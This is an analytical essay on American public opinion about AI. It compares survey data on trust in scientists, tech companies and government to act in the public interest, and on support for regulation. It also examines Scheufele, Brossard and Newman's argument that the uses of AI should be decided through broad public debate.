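The group has almost no data on catastrophic risk from AI. Neither of its public surveys on AI reports a question about experts' warnings of catastrophe, human extinction or people losing control of AI. The closest questions in 2025 concern what generative AI can do now. In that survey, 41.5% agreed and 33.3% disagreed that such systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 22.3% thought the systems could make the right decisions without human supervision. In 2020, 64.6% thought it likely or certain that AI would give some people too much power, but that is a fear about the people using it. In its article for The Conversation, the group conceded that AI "might not wipe out humanity anytime soon" before turning to the disruption it expected sooner.

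A general question about risk to society can't show whether people accept experts' views of AI risk. Someone who answers "very risky" may be thinking of lost jobs, false information or human extinction, and a scientist's warning about one of these might not change their view of the others. The interviews ended on 16 October 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026, so neither survey could show whether those incidents, or what experts said about them, made people who trust science more worried than people who don't.

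## Whom Americans trust to look after the public interest in AI

People can accept a scientist's estimate of AI risk and still doubt that scientists, companies or officials will put the public first. In 2020, Brossard's research group (Calice and colleagues) asked people how much they trusted twelve groups to keep society's best interest in mind as AI developed.

| Group | Mostly trust or trust very much | At least somewhat trust |
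|---|---|---|
| University scientists | 23.2% | 62.3% |
| Law enforcement agencies, such as the FBI | 19.1% | 54.1% |
| Industry scientists | 17.8% | 57.6% |
| US court system | 17.6% | 53.6% |
| Digital rights groups | 17.3% | 54.9% |
| White House | 16.3% | 42.0% |
| Amazon | 14.9% | 46.1% |
| Apple | 14.4% | 45.1% |
| Google | 14.0% | 45.1% |
| Regulatory agencies | 13.6% | 52.6% |
| Facebook | 9.5% | 29.5% |
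| Congress | 8.5% | 34.6% |

No group did well when only the top two trust answers were counted. University scientists ranked first, but more people distrusted them (37.7%) than chose either of those answers. Including "somewhat trust" raises their figure to 62.3%. Calice and colleagues use the stricter count to rank the groups and the looser one to compare the parties, so readers can easily come away from their report with two very different impressions of public trust.

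The cut-off also changes the order. On the stricter count, regulators do no better than Amazon, Apple or Google, but they lead all three by about 7 points once "somewhat trust" is included. Few people had strong faith in regulators, but fewer people distrusted them than distrusted the companies. The survey's wording may have lowered trust in regulators, because its examples were the Department of Transportation and the Department of Defense, and the Department of Defense is better known for using AI than for regulating it.

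Democrats and Republicans disagreed about two of the twelve groups. Among Democrats, 79.4% had at least some trust in university scientists, compared with 47.8% of Republicans. For the White House, then held by Donald Trump, the figures were 27.4% and 68.4%. Calice and colleagues describe trust in the other groups as generally consistent between the parties, and trust in Facebook differed by less than a percentage point. If the parties also had similar trust in industry scientists, Republicans' doubts about university scientists in 2020 may have had as much to do with universities as with science.

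The list of companies is now badly dated. Google is still a leading AI developer, but OpenAI was not on the list and Anthropic did not yet exist. The group's report on its 2025 AI survey does not include the question. In the survey's closest item, 28.9% agreed that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT "are designed to operate with the public's best interest", and 41.6% disagreed.

### AI scientists, companies and government since 2020

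Americans think less of scientists who work on AI than of scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national probability panel run by the polling firm SSRS, with 1,716 adults in the February 2025 round. Respondents rated scientists from 1 to 5 on thirteen qualities. AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general.

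The averages for competence were much closer, at 3.65 and 3.91. AI scientists also scored lower on sharing the respondent's values (2.67 against 3.19), and their lowest score was for unintended consequences (2.33). People seem to accept that AI scientists are competent but have more doubts about their motives and foresight. The ratings barely changed between 2024 and 2025.

Ratings of AI scientists had little to do with politics. In 2025, liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. Walter, the lead author, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the University of Pennsylvania institute behind the surveys, that AI had not become politicized, "at least not yet". This seems at odds with the large party split over university scientists in 2020. The term "AI scientists" may make people think of company researchers,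 about whom the parties apparently differed little, but neither survey tested this explanation.

Confidence in AI companies is low and has changed little. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 59% had little or none. Both figures were the same in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Chatbot use rose from a third of adults to about half between the two surveys, without a rise in confidence in the companies.

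Other 2026 polls had similar results, although they asked different questions. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) cites a CNN poll in which 69% trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users, a narrower question than whether they do what is best for society. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that people dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence on lawmakers. Navigator is a progressive pollster, and some of this polling covered only closely contested congressional districts.

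Confidence in the government is no higher. In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Pew asked whether the government would act effectively and whether companies would act responsibly, so the results don't show which one people think has good intentions.

The overall change was small, but the parties moved in opposite directions. According to ABC News, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the second. As with the White House in 2020, many people seem to think of the president when they answer a question about government and AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found in October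 that a majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democrats were trusted only slightly more than Republicans on the issue, and many people trusted neither party or were unsure.

Most Americans want more regulation of AI despite distrust of government. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 topline report on AI, 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Only 8% said it had done too much. In an earlier round, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were unsure. These answers are compatible with Pew's, since people who think the government is regulating badly may well want it to do more.

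In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND, a research organization, looked for institutions that might do better. They presented the paper at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Their survey, conducted in March and April 2025, covered 2,000 adults on RAND's panel, with answers weighted to match the adult population. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10.

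Respondents agreed much less about who should be in charge. Asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, they could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership or a multinational partnership. They could also say no oversight was necessary, or choose "none of the above", which was the most common answer. More than half of those who picked an institution chose one of the two partnerships.

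Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of every institution on the list, which seems quite likely given Pew's results. In their regression, which compares each choice with "none of the above", people who gave more importance to monitoring leaned toward public and international bodies. For each extra point of importance, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership were about 23% higher and the odds of choosing the US government about 12% higher, while the odds of choosing private firms were about 9% lower.

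The paper is weaker evidence on who should regulate AI, because someone might want a company to run a system and the government to regulate it. The options also left out scientists and universities, so the group that came first in 2020 could not do so again.

### The argument for public debate

In their 2023 article for The Conversation, Scheufele, Brossard and Newman use the 2020 figures to argue that decisions about the future of AI need broad public debate and should not be left to tech leaders and policymakers alone.

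They argue that technical experts can explain what AI can do, but that what it should be used for is a question of values. One of the article's examples is an AI system that assigns scarce respirators during a pandemic. An engineer can measure how well the system predicts which patients will survive. But knowing how to build it does not help much with the moral question of whether a hospital should favor the patients most likely to survive, the youngest or those who have waited longest.

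The distinction is sound, but facts and values are hard to separate in practice. If the respirator system made more mistakes with one group of patients, people would need to know how many more to judge whether using it was fair. Both the authors and the public accept that public debate needs good science. In the group's 2025 AI survey, people wanted 57% of future debate about AI policy to focus on science and 42% on the public's values.

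The article goes further when it says that answers about the proper uses of AI "can only emerge from public debates". But legislatures, courts and hospital ethics committees routinely settle questions of value, and voters can remove legislators whose values they dislike. The authors' best reply is their own finding that only 8.5% of Americans mostly or fully trusted Congress on AI. If people don't trust the usual way their values reach policy, there is a good case for adding another. However, the survey did not ask about public hearings or citizens' panels, so it can't show that people would trust those more.

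The authors also argue that small meetings of experts overlook things the public cares about. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference in Pacific Grove, California, where scientists and policymakers met to decide the future of recombinant DNA research, which involves moving genes from one organism into another. The public had very little input. The authors argue that wider participation would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and that this might have prevented the high prices of recent gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease.

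Patients would plausibly have raised cost. The claim about prices is much more speculative, because those treatments arrived almost half a century later, and a discussion in 1975 would have had to influence patents, insurers and drug-pricing law to affect their price.

The article describes the same pattern in AI. Researchers held another small meeting in Pacific Grove in 2017 to agree on principles for AI, and in 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer planned forums where Washington policymakers would hear from tech leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Yet the 2017 principles cover safety, transparency and sharing the benefits of AI widely. When Brossard's group asked Americans in 2025 which principles should guide AI research and development, their priorities included safety, transparency and accountability. Experts meeting alone can evidently identify many of the public's values. They have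 less claim to decide which value should take priority when two conflict, such as when publishing details of a model would make it easier to misuse.

A later review by the same group supports the argument better than Asilomar does. In *Societal guardrails for AI?*, Eom, Newman and colleagues (2024) examined fifteen US surveys from the previous four years and found that the public was divided and that opinions depended on how AI was used. People welcomed AI for skin cancer screening, for example, but most wanted society to address problems such as racial bias and inequity before AI was widely used. Policymakers who knew only whether people were for or against AI would miss these conditions. The review also found a general call for more regulation and government oversight, though people can want AI supervised without wanting to take part themselves.

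### Does the public want a say?

In 2020, 64.6% of respondents agreed that the public should have a say in how society applies scientific research and technology, and only 10.4% disagreed. The article cites this result to answer the objection that most people, knowing little about AI, may prefer to leave it to those who know more.

The 2025 results are less encouraging. Mackey and colleagues found that 49% of respondents thought public opinion should play an important role in guiding policy on scientific issues, while 51% thought it should not because the issues are too complex for the average person to understand.

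The 2020 and 2025 surveys asked different questions, so the gap of almost 16 points does not mean that support fell by that much. In 2020 people rated a single statement and could choose a neutral answer, and it is easy to agree that the public should have "a say". In 2025 they had to choose between two statements, only one of which came with a reason. A person could consistently want the public to have some say and still not want public opinion to play an important role in policy. The results suggest that most Americans like the principle of public involvement but are evenly split when they have to weigh it against the difficulty of the subject.

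Lack of knowledge does not explain the public's distrust. In 2020, 79.7% of the people who scored highest on the survey's factual questions about AI distrusted Facebook to keep society's interest in mind, compared with 67.7% of those who scored lowest. Distrust of the White House was also higher among the better informed, while distrust of university scientists was about the same in both groups.

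Mackey and colleagues also asked what science events, such as festivals, should let the public do.

| Science events should… | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let me express ethical and societal concerns | 77.7% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Give the public a say in stopping work that crosses moral boundaries | 51.3% | 44.5% | 60.5% |
| Let me try to change scientists' minds about the ethics of their research | 47.7% | 43.9% | 52.4% |
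| Let people like me tell scientists that some research is off-limits | 38.4% | 32.2% | 46.7% |
| Let me try to change how scientists do their research | 35.4% | 31.8% | 39.9% |

Many more people want to voice concerns than want to direct research. Republicans and Democrats are equally keen to be heard, but Republicans are considerably more likely to want the power to stop or restrict research, which makes sense if they trust scientists' motives less. The setting may lower the numbers, because someone who doesn't want to argue with a scientist at a festival might still want a vote or a public hearing.

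Expecting scientists to ignore them does not seem to be the main reason for people's reluctance. Just over half (53.3%) thought scientists want to engage with the public about ethical and societal concerns, but only 40.8% thought scientists value hearing views that may change their minds about the ethics of their field. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to think scientists value such views (33.1% compared with 48.5%), yet they want more control over research than Democrats do.

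Some of that reluctance could instead come from people who are happy to leave decisions to scientists, but most Americans seem to want scientists to advise rather than govern. In the 2025 surveys, 79.2% wanted science events to help them learn what scientists recommend for public policy or daily life, and a majority wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Only 29.4% agreed that science should set society's goals, while 41.9% disagreed. Agreement may be lower nationally, because this volunteer panel appears to think somewhat better of scientists than the public does. Even among Democrats, most of whom trusted scientists' motives, only 38.5% wanted science to set society's goals.
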